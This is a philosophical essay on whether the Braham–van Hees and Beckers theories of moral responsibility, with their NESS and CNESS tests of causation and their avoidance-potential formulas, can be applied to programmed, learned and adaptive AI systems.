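# Applying the Agency, Causal Relevancy and Avoidance-Opportunity Conditions to Autonomous Artificial Systems

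## The three conditions as defined for human agents

An agent is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to praise or blame the agent for it. Moral responsibility differs from legal liability, which the law can impose on someone who did nothing wrong. It also differs from causation, since a toddler who knocks over a lamp may cause a fire but is not to blame for it. Most theories of moral responsibility deal with individual humans, and some deal with groups such as companies and committees. Software now steers cars, sets prices and selects military targets without a person directing each move, and when something goes wrong, people ask who is to blame, and sometimes whether the machine itself could be.

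Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees set out a theory of human moral responsibility in a 2009 draft, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, and published the finished article under the same title in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 2012. The theory is precise enough to try applying to machines. It addresses what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which many people together cause a harm but no single person's action was necessary or sufficient for it, as when herders overgraze a common pasture or drivers warm the climate. Braham and van Hees thought it premature to conclude that nobody in particular is to blame in such cases, because nobody had spelled out the conditions for blame and checked them for each person.

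### What the theory asks

On this account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if she meets three conditions. The agency condition requires that her conduct came from her own autonomous choice. The causal relevancy condition requires that her conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, though perhaps only one of several. The avoidance-opportunity condition requires that she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

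Braham and van Hees's later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), gives an example of how each condition can fail. A sleepwalker is not responsible for the mess he makes, because he lacks agency. Someone who had nothing to do with President Kennedy's assassination is not responsible for it, because nothing he did was causally relevant. A bank teller is not responsible for a robbery that she could not have stopped, or could have stopped only by seriously risking her life. Criminal law similarly requires a voluntary act that the accused had a "reasonable opportunity to avoid", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* notes.

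The theory concerns responsibility for outcomes that have already happened, such as a bare pasture or Jones's death. It does not assess people's character. Braham and van Hees remark that we may think less of a woman who squanders her talents without holding her to account for it, since it may be none of our business. The theory also does not prescribe what people ought to do next, though by the end of the draft Braham and van Hees say that a person responsible for a bad outcome could and should have acted differently.

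It is less clear how much agency the theory requires. The formal part of the draft requires very little: players must have consistent preferences, choose what is advantageous by their own standards (which may be altruistic), and be able to reason from means to ends. The surrounding prose describes a richer kind of agent, one who reflects on beliefs and desires, responds to reasons and makes plans. The 2018 paper says that the required autonomy usually includes an ability to distinguish right from wrong. A chess program arguably fits the formal description but plainly does not fit the richer one. The difference hardly matters for adult humans, nearly all of whom fit both, but it may determine whether a machine counts as an agent.

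### Being a cause

By the everyday test, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when there are more causes than the outcome required, as happens when many people contribute to it (the problem of "many hands"). Braham and van Hees therefore use the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), a standard from legal theory. Under this test, something is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that all held and together guaranteed the outcome, and if the rest of that set would not have guaranteed it alone.

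Their example is a jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Three walkers, whom we can call Ann, Ben and Cy, find her. Lifting the trunk takes two people, but all three join in and free her. If Ann had stood back, Ben and Cy would still have freed the jogger, so by the everyday test Ann's effort was not a cause of the rescue. The same reasoning applies to Ben and Cy, which leads to the absurd result that none of them caused the rescue. However, Ann and Ben's lifting was enough to free the jogger whatever Cy did, whereas Ben's lifting alone would not have been enough. Ann is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, so her lifting was a cause. Each walker belongs to two such pairs, so each one's lifting was a cause of the rescue.

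Braham and van Hees use game theory to state this generally. A game consists of the players, the courses of action open to each (their strategies, which include doing nothing), and a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies. A player is a cause of an outcome if the player belongs to some group whose actions guaranteed the outcome regardless of what everyone outside the group did, and the actions of the group without that player did not guarantee it. Every player who is a cause therefore had some alternative, because the player could have done something that might have led to a different outcome, depending on what others did. That kind of alternative is far too weak to justify blame, so the avoidance-opportunity condition has to require a stronger one.

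### Avoidance potential and the two snipers

Under the theory, people must avoid being a cause of the bad outcome, whether or not they could have prevented it. The avoidance potential of a course of action is the degree to which it keeps the agent from being a cause, given what others may do. Braham and van Hees's Two Snipers case shows the difference between avoiding being a cause and preventing the outcome.

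Two snipers have the same victim in their sights and must decide at the same moment whether to fire. Either bullet would be fatal. Sniper 2 strictly prefers to shoot the victim himself, even if Sniper 1 also shoots, so he will certainly fire. Both fire, and the victim dies. Sniper 1 could deny responsibility on the obvious ground that the victim would have died whatever he did.

Here are the four possible combinations, from Sniper 1's side.

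| Sniper 1 | Sniper 2 | Victim | Is Sniper 1 a cause of the death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| shoots | shoots | dies | yes |
| shoots | holds fire | dies | yes |
| holds fire | shoots | dies | no |
| holds fire | holds fire | lives | no, there is no death |

In the top row, Sniper 1's shot guarantees the death by itself. Without that shot, only the empty set remains, and it does not guarantee the death because the rules of the game allow both snipers to hold fire. Sniper 1 is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is Sniper 2. In the third row, Sniper 2's shot guarantees the death by itself and Sniper 1's holding fire adds nothing, so Sniper 1 is not a cause.

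Since Sniper 2 is certain to shoot, only the first and third rows are possible. If Sniper 1 shoots, he is certain to be a cause of the death, so shooting has an avoidance potential of 0. If he holds fire, he is certain not to be a cause, so holding fire has an avoidance potential of 1. Because holding fire had the higher avoidance potential, he is responsible, provided that it was reasonable to expect him to hold fire. His defence was true but irrelevant, because he could have avoided being a cause of the death even though he could not have saved the victim.

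Under the theory, Sniper 2 could not instead defend himself by saying that, given his preferences, he was always going to shoot. Only the other players' likely conduct limits what counts as possible for a player, not his own inclinations. Braham and van Hees add that if Sniper 1 had been just as set on killing, so that only one outcome could be expected, neither man would escape responsibility. The 2012 article also applies the theory to Frankfurt's well-known example, in which a hidden bystander would have forced the same result had the agent wavered.

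The verdict on the snipers looks right, but the 2009 draft also contains a less violent case with the same structure, where Braham and van Hees lean towards the opposite verdict. Joan would like to go to a wedding with two friends. One is going to a Bob Dylan concert regardless, and the other will go to the wedding only if all three do, so Joan goes to the cinema with her. Braham and van Hees say that Joan rightly blames herself for missing the wedding, but that it would be counterintuitive to hold her responsible for the three of them not being there together, since that was never feasible. Their definition does hold her responsible. Joan's going to the cinema was enough to guarantee that the three would not be at the wedding together, so it was a cause. Had she gone to the wedding alone, her friend's going to the concert would have guaranteed the same outcome, and Joan's choice would not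 have been a cause. Her avoidance potentials are therefore 0 and 1, the same as Sniper 1's. One can accept the verdict on Joan as harmless because so little is at stake. Anyone who rejects it has to explain why Sniper 1 is different, and the formula doesn't provide that explanation.

### Counting or probability

The measure changed between versions of the theory. In the 2009 draft, the avoidance potential of an action is a count. One takes every combination of the others' choices that rational players might produce and counts those in which the agent would not be a cause. Later statements use probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe the avoidance potential of the 2012 article as, roughly, the probability that an action does not result in the outcome. Beckers (2019), in *Formalizing the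 Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, states the 2012 condition as a belief that some reasonable alternative was "less likely to NESS-cause" the outcome. Braham and van Hees's own paper of 2018 gives the formula outright. For an agent who takes action *s*, the avoidance potential for an outcome *A* is

ρ(*A*, *s*) = the sum of *p*(*t*) over every *t* in which the agent, doing *s*, is not a cause of *A*,

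where *t* stands for a combination of everyone else's actions and *p*(*t*) for the probability that the agent's distribution gives it. The result lies between 0 and 1. The probabilistic version is the one that later work on AI takes up, and the better one to carry forward.

Both methods give 0 and 1 in Two Snipers, but they can differ in other cases. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet but forgot to say whether at Grand Central Station or at Café Central, and they end up in different places. If each venue was equally likely, both choices had an avoidance potential of one half. Neither friend had an option with a higher avoidance potential, and Braham and van Hees conclude that neither is responsible for the missed meeting. If one friend was instead 90 per cent sure that the other would pick the café but went to the station anyway, his choice had an avoidance potential of 0.1 when 0.9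 was available, so he is responsible. Counting combinations would miss this difference, because each venue has one favourable combination.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say their gloss is rough, and the imprecision matters. Avoidance potential has to be the probability that the agent is not a cause of the outcome. If it were the probability that the outcome does not happen, both of Sniper 1's options would score 0, since the victim dies either way, and Sniper 1 would not be held responsible.

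### Which alternatives count

An agent can be blamed for not choosing an alternative with a higher avoidance potential only if it would be reasonable to demand that choice. Suppose a carjacker threatens to kill a driver unless he hands over his car, and tells him that he wants it for a bank robbery. The driver hands it over, the carjacker uses it as the getaway car, and innocent people are injured in the robbery. Handing over the car was a causal contribution, and refusing would have had the higher avoidance potential (the draft says "lower" here, evidently a slip). But the driver might have been killed for refusing, so it would not be reasonable to demand that of him. Braham and van Hees say that refusal was not an eligible alternative, so the driver is not responsible for the robbery.

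Braham and van Hees hold that a man who gives in with a gun to his head still meets the agency condition, because giving in to a threat is a sensible choice by a working agent. He is excused under the avoidance-opportunity condition because he had no acceptable way out.

Formally, eligibility is a function that takes what the other players are doing and returns the set of actions that one may reasonably demand of the agent in those circumstances. It is ordinarily unreasonable to demand that someone lie, but it may be reasonable if only a lie will stop others from doing serious wrong. A herder need not keep every cow off the common if his family would starve, though he may still have to keep some of them off. The full definition is that an agent is responsible for an outcome if and only if what she did was a cause of it and at least one of her eligible alternatives had a higher avoidance potential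 for it. The agency condition is not stated separately because it is built into the decision to treat her as a player.

Braham and van Hees deliberately supply no theory of what is reasonable, though who counts as responsible can depend heavily on which theory is used. They illustrate this with a puzzle from Philip Pettit. Three workers must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They vote on three questions, each decided by majority: whether the danger is serious, whether the device works, and whether the loss of pay is bearable. The device is installed only if all three pass. Each worker votes no on a different question and yes on the other two, so every question passes two to one and the pay cut goes through, although all three workers think it unjustified. Pettit concluded that none of them was individually responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that he overlooked insincere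 voting. Each worker could have made sure of not being a cause by voting no on all three questions, against his honest opinion on two of them. If insincere voting is an eligible alternative, all three workers are responsible, and if it is not, none of them is. Duijf and Van De Putte have since examined whether such a decision can lack a responsible individual even when insincere voting is eligible.

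The definition also has difficulty with praise. The walkers who freed the jogger surely deserve some credit. But under the definition, Ann is responsible for the rescue only if she had an eligible action that would have kept her out of it. She could have walked on, but nobody would think it reasonable to demand that of her, so walking on was not eligible. The draft also uses a looser sense of eligibility, taken from writings on freedom, in which an action is ineligible if no one in their senses would think of doing it, such as cutting off one's ears. People in their senses do sometimes walk past strangers in trouble, so walking on is eligible in this sense and Ann can be given credit. The definition fits blame better, and most of the argument about machines concerns blame.

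### What the theory takes for granted

The theory assumes agency, and its mathematics does not test for it. The 2018 paper, "setting aside agency completely", takes everyone in the game to meet the condition. This is a fair simplification for voters and herders. But if the formulas classify a machine as responsible, that shows only that the machine would be responsible if it were an agent.

The 2009 draft also assumes that players have complete information about the game. They know what everybody can do and what would follow from every combination of actions, and are unsure only of what the others will choose. In real life, a person may not know, and may have had no way of knowing, that an action could do harm. Philosophers often treat what an agent must know as a separate condition, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* does. Braham and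 van Hees present complete information as a first step, to be relaxed later. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the outcome is fixed once everyone has chosen, so an agent acting alone faces no uncertainty at all. The model therefore does not fit a case such as a lone driver on an icy road. Braham and van Hees also acknowledge that the draft has trouble with conditional strategies, of the form "do this if the other player does that".

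Who can be held responsible also depends on how the game is defined. Suppose a man promises to water his neighbour's plant, forgets, and the plant dies. His omission was a cause, because the plant would have lived had he watered it. But it would also have lived had the Queen of England watered it, so by the same test her omission was a cause too. Braham and van Hees exclude her by not making her a player. Whoever sets up the game therefore decides in advance whose conduct can be judged, and Braham and van Hees concede that there is no morally neutral way to do this. The verdict can also depend on where the game starts. A committee member who voted against a bad decision looks blameless if the game contains only the vote, but she may share responsibility if it starts with the founding of the committee, because without her agreement to join there might have been no vote.

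With machines, the choice of whom or what to count as a player is unusually open. A modeller can treat a car's software as a player with two strategies, brake and do not brake, or include it in the rule that turns actions into outcomes, alongside the friction of the tyres. In the second case, the players are the engineers, the company and the person in the driving seat. The formulas work in both cases but give different lists of responsible parties. To choose between them, the modeller must already have a view about whether the software is an agent.

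### Programmed, learned and adaptive systems

In the agency condition, "autonomous" has its philosophical meaning and describes someone who governs her own conduct in light of reasons. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it operates without an outside controller. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous only in the engineering sense.

A programmed system follows rules that somebody wrote. If a heating controller switches on at 18 degrees, an engineer put that number in the code, and anyone can read it to see why the heating came on. For a learned system, engineers write a training procedure instead. They choose data for the system to imitate or rewards for it to pursue, and the procedure adjusts many internal numbers until the system scores well. Nobody writes down what the system should do in each situation, and its makers often learn what it does by watching it. Language models are learned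 systems, and so is the part of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians. Many learned systems stop changing once they go into service, but adaptive systems continue to change. For example, a pricing program that tries prices and revises its approach every night based on sales may, after a year, do things its makers never saw in testing.

None of this makes a machine an agent. A spam filter is a learned system, and nobody thinks it makes autonomous choices in the philosopher's sense. The more immediate effect is on the people who build the system. The engineer who typed 18 could have typed 20 and knew what would follow, so the assumption of complete information is not far off. The team behind a learned system had vaguer alternatives, such as using different data, testing for another month, or not releasing it. Even after a particular accident, it may be very hard to say how much any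 of these would have lowered the probability that the team was a cause of it. With an adaptive system, the team must also account for behaviour that did not exist when they made their decisions.

Whether the machine is responsible is a separate question from whether the people who built, sold or used it are. People and devices share tasks and affect one another, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes, makes it harder to identify who or what is responsible. Some philosophers think machines could be responsible. The thesis *Agency as difference-making*, for instance, argues that artificially intelligent systems may be agents in the sense that responsibility requires. Even if that is right, it does not excuse the people, because in Braham and van Hees's theory one party's responsibility does not reduce another's. Sniper 1 is just as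 responsible when Sniper 2 is responsible too, and the same would hold for an engineer whose machine was responsible. Nor does the engineer become responsible just because the machine is not, since she must meet all three conditions herself. If nobody meets them and blame still seems called for, the result is what writers on AI call a responsibility gap.

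## A definition of responsibility written for AI systems

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) revised Braham and van Hees's theory for AI systems. He wanted a definition that people could apply to the decisions of present-day systems, and that the systems themselves could use to avoid actions that would make them responsible for harm. He therefore required only minimal agency and wrote the definition in the language of causal models, which software can process.

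On Beckers's account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible by doing something else. The control condition replaces Braham and van Hees's agency condition, and the belief condition replaces their avoidance-opportunity condition. As stated, the definition is circular because it uses the word "responsible". Beckers removes the circularity by spelling out what the agent must have believed, and much of his argument concerns how best to do that.

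Beckers also means less by "responsible" than Braham and van Hees do. An agent can be responsible without deserving blame, and how bad the alternatives were for the agent matters only when assessing blame. His definition therefore has no counterpart to Braham and van Hees's requirement of an eligible alternative. The driver who gave his car to an armed carjacker could have refused, and if he believed that refusing would make the robbery less likely, he is responsible for it in Beckers's sense, though nobody need blame him. Likewise, a machine that meets the definition can be considered for blame but does not necessarily deserve it.

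### Causal models

A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each variable that the model explains. Suppose a thermostat turns on a boiler when the outdoor temperature falls below 5 degrees, and the boiler heats a radiator. One equation describes how the boiler's state depends on the temperature, and another describes how the radiator's state depends on the boiler. The outdoor temperature comes from outside the model, and Beckers calls its value the context. Given a context, the equations determine the values of all the other variables.

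To find out what would have happened if the boiler had been off, we replace the boiler's equation with the value "off" and recalculate. The radiator goes cold but the weather doesn't change, because changes pass only from causes to effects. Probabilities represent an agent's beliefs, because the agent may be unsure which context holds or which equations are right.

Braham and van Hees's games map the players' strategies directly to an outcome, without the steps in between, so a game amounts to a causal model with a single equation. That is enough for two snipers whose bullets strike at the same instant, but not for cases in which it matters how the outcome came about.

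### When one bullet arrives first

Suppose two assassins shoot at a victim, one slightly sooner than the other. The first bullet kills the victim, who collapses, so the second misses. One may blame the slower assassin for trying, but he did not cause the death. When the case is modelled as a game, his shot guarantees the death whatever the faster assassin does, because it would have hit if the other had not fired. The game-theoretic NESS test therefore counts him as a cause, as Beckers had already pointed out in 2019. The table of strategies and outcomes is the same as when both bullets hit together, so no test that uses only the table can distinguish the two cases. McHugh (2020), in *Moral Responsibility*, makes the same general objection to one-shot games, using a two-member committee and two ways of counting its votes.

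Beckers adds a variable for each bullet. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ stand for the faster and the slower man shooting, *B*₁ and *B*₂ for their bullets hitting, and *D* for the death.

*B*₁ = *A*₁
*B*₂ = *A*₂ and not *B*₁
*D* = *B*₁ or *B*₂

He then applies the NESS test one link at a time. The faster man's shot guarantees that his bullet hits, and the hit guarantees the death, so a chain of causes runs from the shot to the death. The slower man's shot does not lead to a hit, so it starts no such chain.

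Testing link by link creates a new problem. Suppose the faster man holds fire and the slower man kills the victim. The faster man's bullet does not hit, and the absence of that hit, together with the slower man's shot, guarantees that the slower bullet hits and the victim dies. A chain now runs from *not* shooting to the death, which is absurd. Beckers then imagines that the faster man mistakes his rifle for a flare gun and thinks a warning shot would make the victim duck. The faster man would then believe that he could have avoided causing the death by firing, so he would count as responsible for it.

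Beckers's repair is the counterfactual NESS test, or CNESS. An action is a cause only if the agent had an alternative that would not have led to the outcome along the same chain or a shorter one made up of its steps. When the faster man holds fire, the chain to the death runs through both bullets. Had he fired, it would have run through his bullet alone, which is already part of that chain, so holding fire was not a cause. In the original case, he fires, and the chain runs through his bullet alone. Holding fire would have led to the death through the other man's bullet as well, which is not part of that chain, so his shot was a cause.

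Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's rival test also handles the two bullets. It checks whether the outcome would have changed if the action had been different while chosen other facts stayed the same. If the faster man had not fired and the slower bullet had still missed, the victim would have lived. Beckers rejects this test because of cases like the following. *A* loads *B*'s gun, and *C* will shoot a prisoner only if *B* does not. *B* does not shoot, so *C* does, and the prisoner dies. The prisoner would have lived only if *A* had left the gun empty and *B* had pulled the trigger, so the test counts the loading as part of a cause, although the loaded gun never fired.

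Beckers also borrows an objection from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders his men to join him in shooting someone, and they all obey. Any one of the shots would have been fatal, yet under the test only the leader is a cause. Much software acts on instructions, so a test that doesn't treat the obedient gang members as causes would tend to exclude the software too.

### Avoiding the outcome or avoiding causing it

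Braham and van Hees compare actions by the probability that the agent will be a cause of the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare them by the probability of the outcome itself, and they also take account of cost. For an outcome *O*, the blameworthiness of doing *a* when one could have done *b* is

[P(*O* if *a*) − P(*O* if *b*)] × (*N* − extra cost of *b*) / *N*.

Negative differences in probability and negative extra costs count as zero. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives. The modeller chooses *N*, which must be larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger *N* makes cost matter less. In one example, six people will die unless an agent pulls a lever. If he pulls it, five still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of 0.2. If pulling the lever costs nothing, an agent who leaves it alone has a blameworthiness of 0.8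 for the sixth death and none for the other five. If he could have saved someone only by giving up his own life, the cost would bring his blameworthiness close to zero. The definition therefore discounts costly alternatives gradually, whereas an eligibility condition excludes ineligible ones entirely.

The two approaches disagree when the outcome will happen whatever any one agent does. Each member of a trained firing squad may be certain that the prisoner will die whether or not he shoots. His shot then makes no difference to the probability of death, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition every member has zero blameworthiness. They find a similar result disconcerting for fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. They suggest judging the group as a whole and then dividing the blame among its members, but don't specify how. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody is responsible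 for the prisoner's death, and agrees with Braham and van Hees on this case.

He sides with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner in a case about a bomb with two switches and three detonators. Detonator 1 works when switch 1 alone is on, detonator 2 works when switch 2 alone is on, and detonator 3 works whenever switch 1 is on. Assassin 2 controls switch 2 and reasonably believes there is a 0.6 probability that Assassin 1 will turn on switch 1. Assassin 2 turns on switch 2, Assassin 1 leaves switch 1 off, and detonator 2 sets off the bomb.

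| Assassin 2's choice | Probability of an explosion | Probability that his choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| turns on switch 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| leaves switch 2 off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If both switches are on, only detonator 3 works, and it depends on switch 1 alone. Turning on switch 2 therefore causes the explosion only if switch 1 is off, which has a probability of 0.4. If switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off, detonators 1 and 3 both work. Detonator 1 works partly because switch 2 is off, so leaving switch 2 off has a 0.6 probability of causing the explosion. It would be perverse to excuse assassin 2 for minimising his chance of causing the explosion, since he did so by making the explosion certain.

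Beckers concludes that an agent should first make the harm as unlikely as possible, and only then try to avoid being its cause. Under his full definition, an agent with control over its action is responsible for an outcome if the action was a CNESS-cause of it and the agent believed that some alternative

- would have made the outcome less likely, or
- would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

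Assassin 2 is responsible because leaving the switch off would have made an explosion less likely. The members of the firing squad are responsible because each could have avoided being a cause without making the death more likely.

The degree of responsibility combines the two comparisons. One takes the actions that make the outcome least likely and, among those, one that is least likely to cause it. Call this best alternative *b*. If the agent is responsible for an outcome *O* after doing *a*, the degree is

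*d* = [P(*O* if *a*) − P(*O* if *b*)] + α × [P(*a* causes *O*) − P(*b* causes *O*)],

where a negative second bracket counts as zero and α sets how much causing matters beside the outcome. For Assassin 2, the best alternative was to leave the switch off. The first bracket is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The second is 0.4 − 0.6, which is negative and counts as zero. His degree of responsibility is 0.4, whatever the value of α.

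The measure also gives different degrees of responsibility to people who do the same thing with different expectations. Suppose a reliable assassin and a hesitant one shoot at once, and either bullet is enough to kill. The reliable one thought there was a 0.1 chance that the other would fire, so by his own estimate his shot raised the probability of death by 0.9, and his degree is 0.9 + α. The hesitant one expected the other to fire with probability 0.9, so his degree is only 0.1 + α. If both bullets had been needed, the hesitant one would have the higher degree. Beckers reports that the psychologists Kirfel and Lagnado found the same pattern in people's judgements. People assign more responsibility to the person who acted typically when one action is enough, and to the person who acted untypically when both are needed.

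Beckers does not give α a value, and some comparisons depend on it. A lone sniper whose victim would otherwise have lived has a degree of responsibility of 1 + α, while a sniper who was certain that another would shoot has a degree of α. If α is small, the second sniper is hardly responsible, which is close to the result Beckers wanted to avoid.

The bomb example is also a weaker objection to the original theory than it appears. If the model leaves out the detonators, the bomb explodes if either switch is on, which is the same rule as in Two Snipers. In Braham and van Hees's kind of game, turning on switch 2 guarantees the explosion and is certain to be a cause of it, while leaving it off is never a cause, so Assassin 2 is responsible, as he should be. The figures of 0.4 and 0.6 appear only when one traces causes through the detonators, so the difficulty comes from combining the avoidance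 potential with a finer test of causation.

Games with more players give Beckers's ordering better support. He mentions Hein Duijf, who used game theory to set out a range of formal conditions for responsibility and work out which imply which. In a two-player game, the action that makes a harm least likely also makes the agent least likely to cause it, provided the agent gives every move of the other player some probability and does not expect his own choice to affect the other player's. Two Snipers is an exception only because Sniper 2 is certain to shoot. With three players, minimising the probability of harm can conflict with minimising the probability of causing it, even without such certainty. In one game, the first action brings a 0.7 probability of harm and the same probability of causing it, while the second brings a 0.8 probability of harm but only a 0.3 probability of causing it.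 The avoidance potential ranks the second action higher, although it makes harm more likely.

### Frankfurt's hidden bystander

Many philosophers have held that a person is responsible for what he did only if he could have done otherwise. *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* describes a counterexample that Harry Frankfurt offered in 1969. Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal this, so he will intervene only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black does not intervene. Jones seems responsible, although Black would have ensured the same result.

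In the version that Beckers takes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Jones poisons Smith. If he had not, Black would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. In a causal model, Smith dies if Jones poisons or shoots him, Jones shoots if Black manipulates him, and Black manipulates him only if Jones has not used poison. The poisoning is a cause of the death under the NESS, CNESS and Halpern–Pearl tests. Jones also meets the belief condition, because he knew nothing of Black and believed that Smith would live unless he poisoned him. Jones is therefore responsible under the definition, and the case poses no difficulty for it.

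Braham and van Hees say that their theory also handles Frankfurt's example. Beckers disagrees, but his objection changed between 2019 and 2023. In 2019, he used a version in which Jones gives a patient a fatal injection, and a hidden bystander would have shot the patient if Jones had not. He argued that the patient's death is certain whatever Jones does, so nothing is needed to guarantee it, Jones is not a cause, and he can never be responsible. In 2023, he argued that Black's waiting in the poisoning case counts as a strategy that guarantees the death, so the theory treats both Jones and Black as causes, although Black did nothing. The 2019 objection applies if the bystander's plan is part of the game's rules, because the death is then unavoidable and nobody causes it. The 2023 objection applies if the bystander is a player who could have chosen another plan, because he and Jones then both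 cause the death.

Black's plan is a conditional strategy, the kind that Braham and van Hees admitted having trouble with in their 2009 draft. In their example, one assassin poisons the victim in the morning. A second can see whether the poison has been given and plans to shoot in the afternoon only if it has not. He never fires, but his plan guarantees the death, so the NESS test makes him a cause. Braham and van Hees call this counterintuitive and say the test should be applied to a game with an order of moves. According to Beckers, they reply in the Frankfurt case that only Jones is in question, and that the theory gives the right verdict on him. This seems a fair defence of the verdict on Jones, provided that Black is a player, but the theory is about shared responsibility and still gives the wrong answer about Black.

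The parties also disagree about what Jones knows. Beckers quotes Braham and van Hees as saying that Frankfurt's text allows us to assume complete information, and objects that the case depends on Jones not knowing about Black. If Jones knew that Black was certain to succeed, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would give him a blameworthiness of zero, even though he meant to kill. They find this reasonable, and compare him to a voter who knows that the army will install his candidate whatever happens. They add that nobody could really be certain of this, so some blame would normally remain. Under Beckers's definition, Jones is still responsible even if he knows, because choosing not to use poison would not have been a cause of the death, although the death was equally likely either way.

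### Acting in turn

The later paper *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) covers games in which people move one after another. It defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the agent had a strategy that could have prevented it. The order of moves matters because someone who moves last and sees what the others have done may be able to prevent an outcome that nobody could have prevented earlier.

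*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) illustrates the idea with a road accident. One author's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry was too heavy for its driver to have prevented the collision by braking, so the driver is not responsible under the definition. The answer might differ if the game began earlier, when the driver could have left a longer gap.

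*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) uses the example of a nuclear missile launch, which requires a president to give the order and two officers to each turn a key. If the missiles are launched, each officer could have prevented it by not turning his key. If the president gives the order and at least one officer refuses, neither officer could have guaranteed a launch by himself. Nobody is then responsible for the missiles not being launched, which is a responsibility gap.

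All three papers credit the principle of alternative possibilities to Frankfurt, who formulated it to attack it. The mistake matters because their definition gives the verdict he found wrong. Under this definition, Jones is not responsible for Smith's death because he could not have prevented it, and neither sniper in Two Snipers is responsible for killing the victim because neither could have guaranteed his survival. Anyone who uses the definition to count responsibility gaps in AI systems will find more of them than Braham and van Hees or Beckers would.

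### Correct operation in a learned system

Beckers discusses control only briefly, proposing that an AI system has control over any action that results from "the correct operation of its program". The meaning is clear for the heating controller set to 18 degrees, because its written rule defines correct operation. The controller operates correctly if the heating comes on at 18, and incorrectly if a broken wire turns it on at 25.

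A learned system has no such rule. Suppose an image classifier labels a poisonous mushroom edible, and someone eats it. The classifier operated correctly in the sense that the computer carried out every calculation as the code required. If correct operation means doing what the makers wanted, it malfunctioned. But makers seldom want harm, so this definition would excuse a system in nearly every case where anyone would ask about its responsibility. Defining correct operation by what the training rewarded may not settle the matter either, because training covers only certain examples. Two classifiers with identical scores on those examples may label a new mushroom differently, and the examples may not determine which one is wrong.

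The most workable reading is that the software and hardware ran without a fault. This excludes crashes, corrupted files and tampering, but includes nearly everything else a learned system does, such as giving answers that a language model picks partly at random from several likely ones. It also includes the conduct of an adaptive system that has drifted far from its makers' plans, as long as its update procedure ran as written.

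Control in this sense excludes little more than malfunctions comparable to a human seizure, so even heating controllers and spam filters have it. Beckers deliberately accepts a minimal notion of agency, but his control condition therefore cannot replace the agency condition, which requires that the conduct came from the agent's own choice. A system that meets all of his conditions may still not be an agent that anyone could sensibly blame.

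It is also unclear which alternatives a learned system has. Beckers assumes a given set of possible actions. A heating controller has two, but a language model can in principle produce any text, so a harmless alternative is nearly always formally available. In Braham and van Hees's theory, an agent's own inclinations do not limit its options. Applied to a language model, this rule would count an answer as an option even if training had made the model almost certain never to give it.

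### What the system believed

Applying the belief condition requires the system's own probability of the harm for each action open to it and, if two actions are tied, its probability of causing the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents do not "have" complete probabilities, and that constructing them takes a good deal of computation. They suggest using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

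The task is fairly easy for some software, such as a planning program that explicitly estimates each move's outcome by simulating it before choosing. Given a list of the causal settings the program considers possible, one can compute the degree of blameworthiness in time that grows moderately (polynomially) with the length of the list. Determining whether an action was a cause is much harder in general.

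Many learned systems contain no such estimates. A system trained by trial and error may learn which actions earn a reward without learning what else they bring about. A classifier may give a probability of 0.8 that a mushroom is edible, but that is not an estimate of what will happen if the classifier labels it edible.

One can ask a language model what probabilities it assigns to outcomes, but its answer is a product of training, like any other output, and may change with the wording of the question. One can also offer it choices and infer the probabilities from what it picks, but this requires knowing what it prefers. A person who refuses a bet, for example, may doubt the odds or dislike gambling. Researchers also use probes, which are small programs trained to predict something from the numbers inside a model as it runs. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model,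 but not that it affected what the model did.

The probabilities must also concern what an action would cause, rather than what tends to accompany it. People in hospital are more often ill than people elsewhere, but that does not mean going to hospital made them ill. A model trained to predict text learns a great deal about which things occur together, but separate tests are needed to find out whether it can also predict the effects of its own actions.

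Rough probabilities may still be enough to decide whether a system meets Beckers's belief condition. Suppose Assassin 2 were a machine, and two methods of reading its beliefs gave different probabilities that switch 1 would be on, 0.6 and 0.3. Turning on switch 2 made the explosion more likely on either figure, so the machine would meet the condition either way. Its degree of responsibility, however, would change considerably, from 0.4 to 0.7 + 0.4α. An investigator who knows only how the system ranked its options can often say whether it meets the condition, but not how responsible it is.

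Ties between probabilities are a bigger problem. Suppose a member of the firing squad believes the prisoner has a 0.999 probability of dying whether or not he shoots. He is responsible, because the probabilities are equal and he could have avoided being a cause. Now suppose he puts the probability at 0.9989 if he shoots, perhaps because his shot might distract a better marksman, and 0.9990 if he does not. Neither part of Beckers's belief condition applies, so he is no longer responsible. People rarely have such exact beliefs, but the probabilities a computer calculates are rarely exactly equal, so a version for machines would have to treat very small differences as ties.

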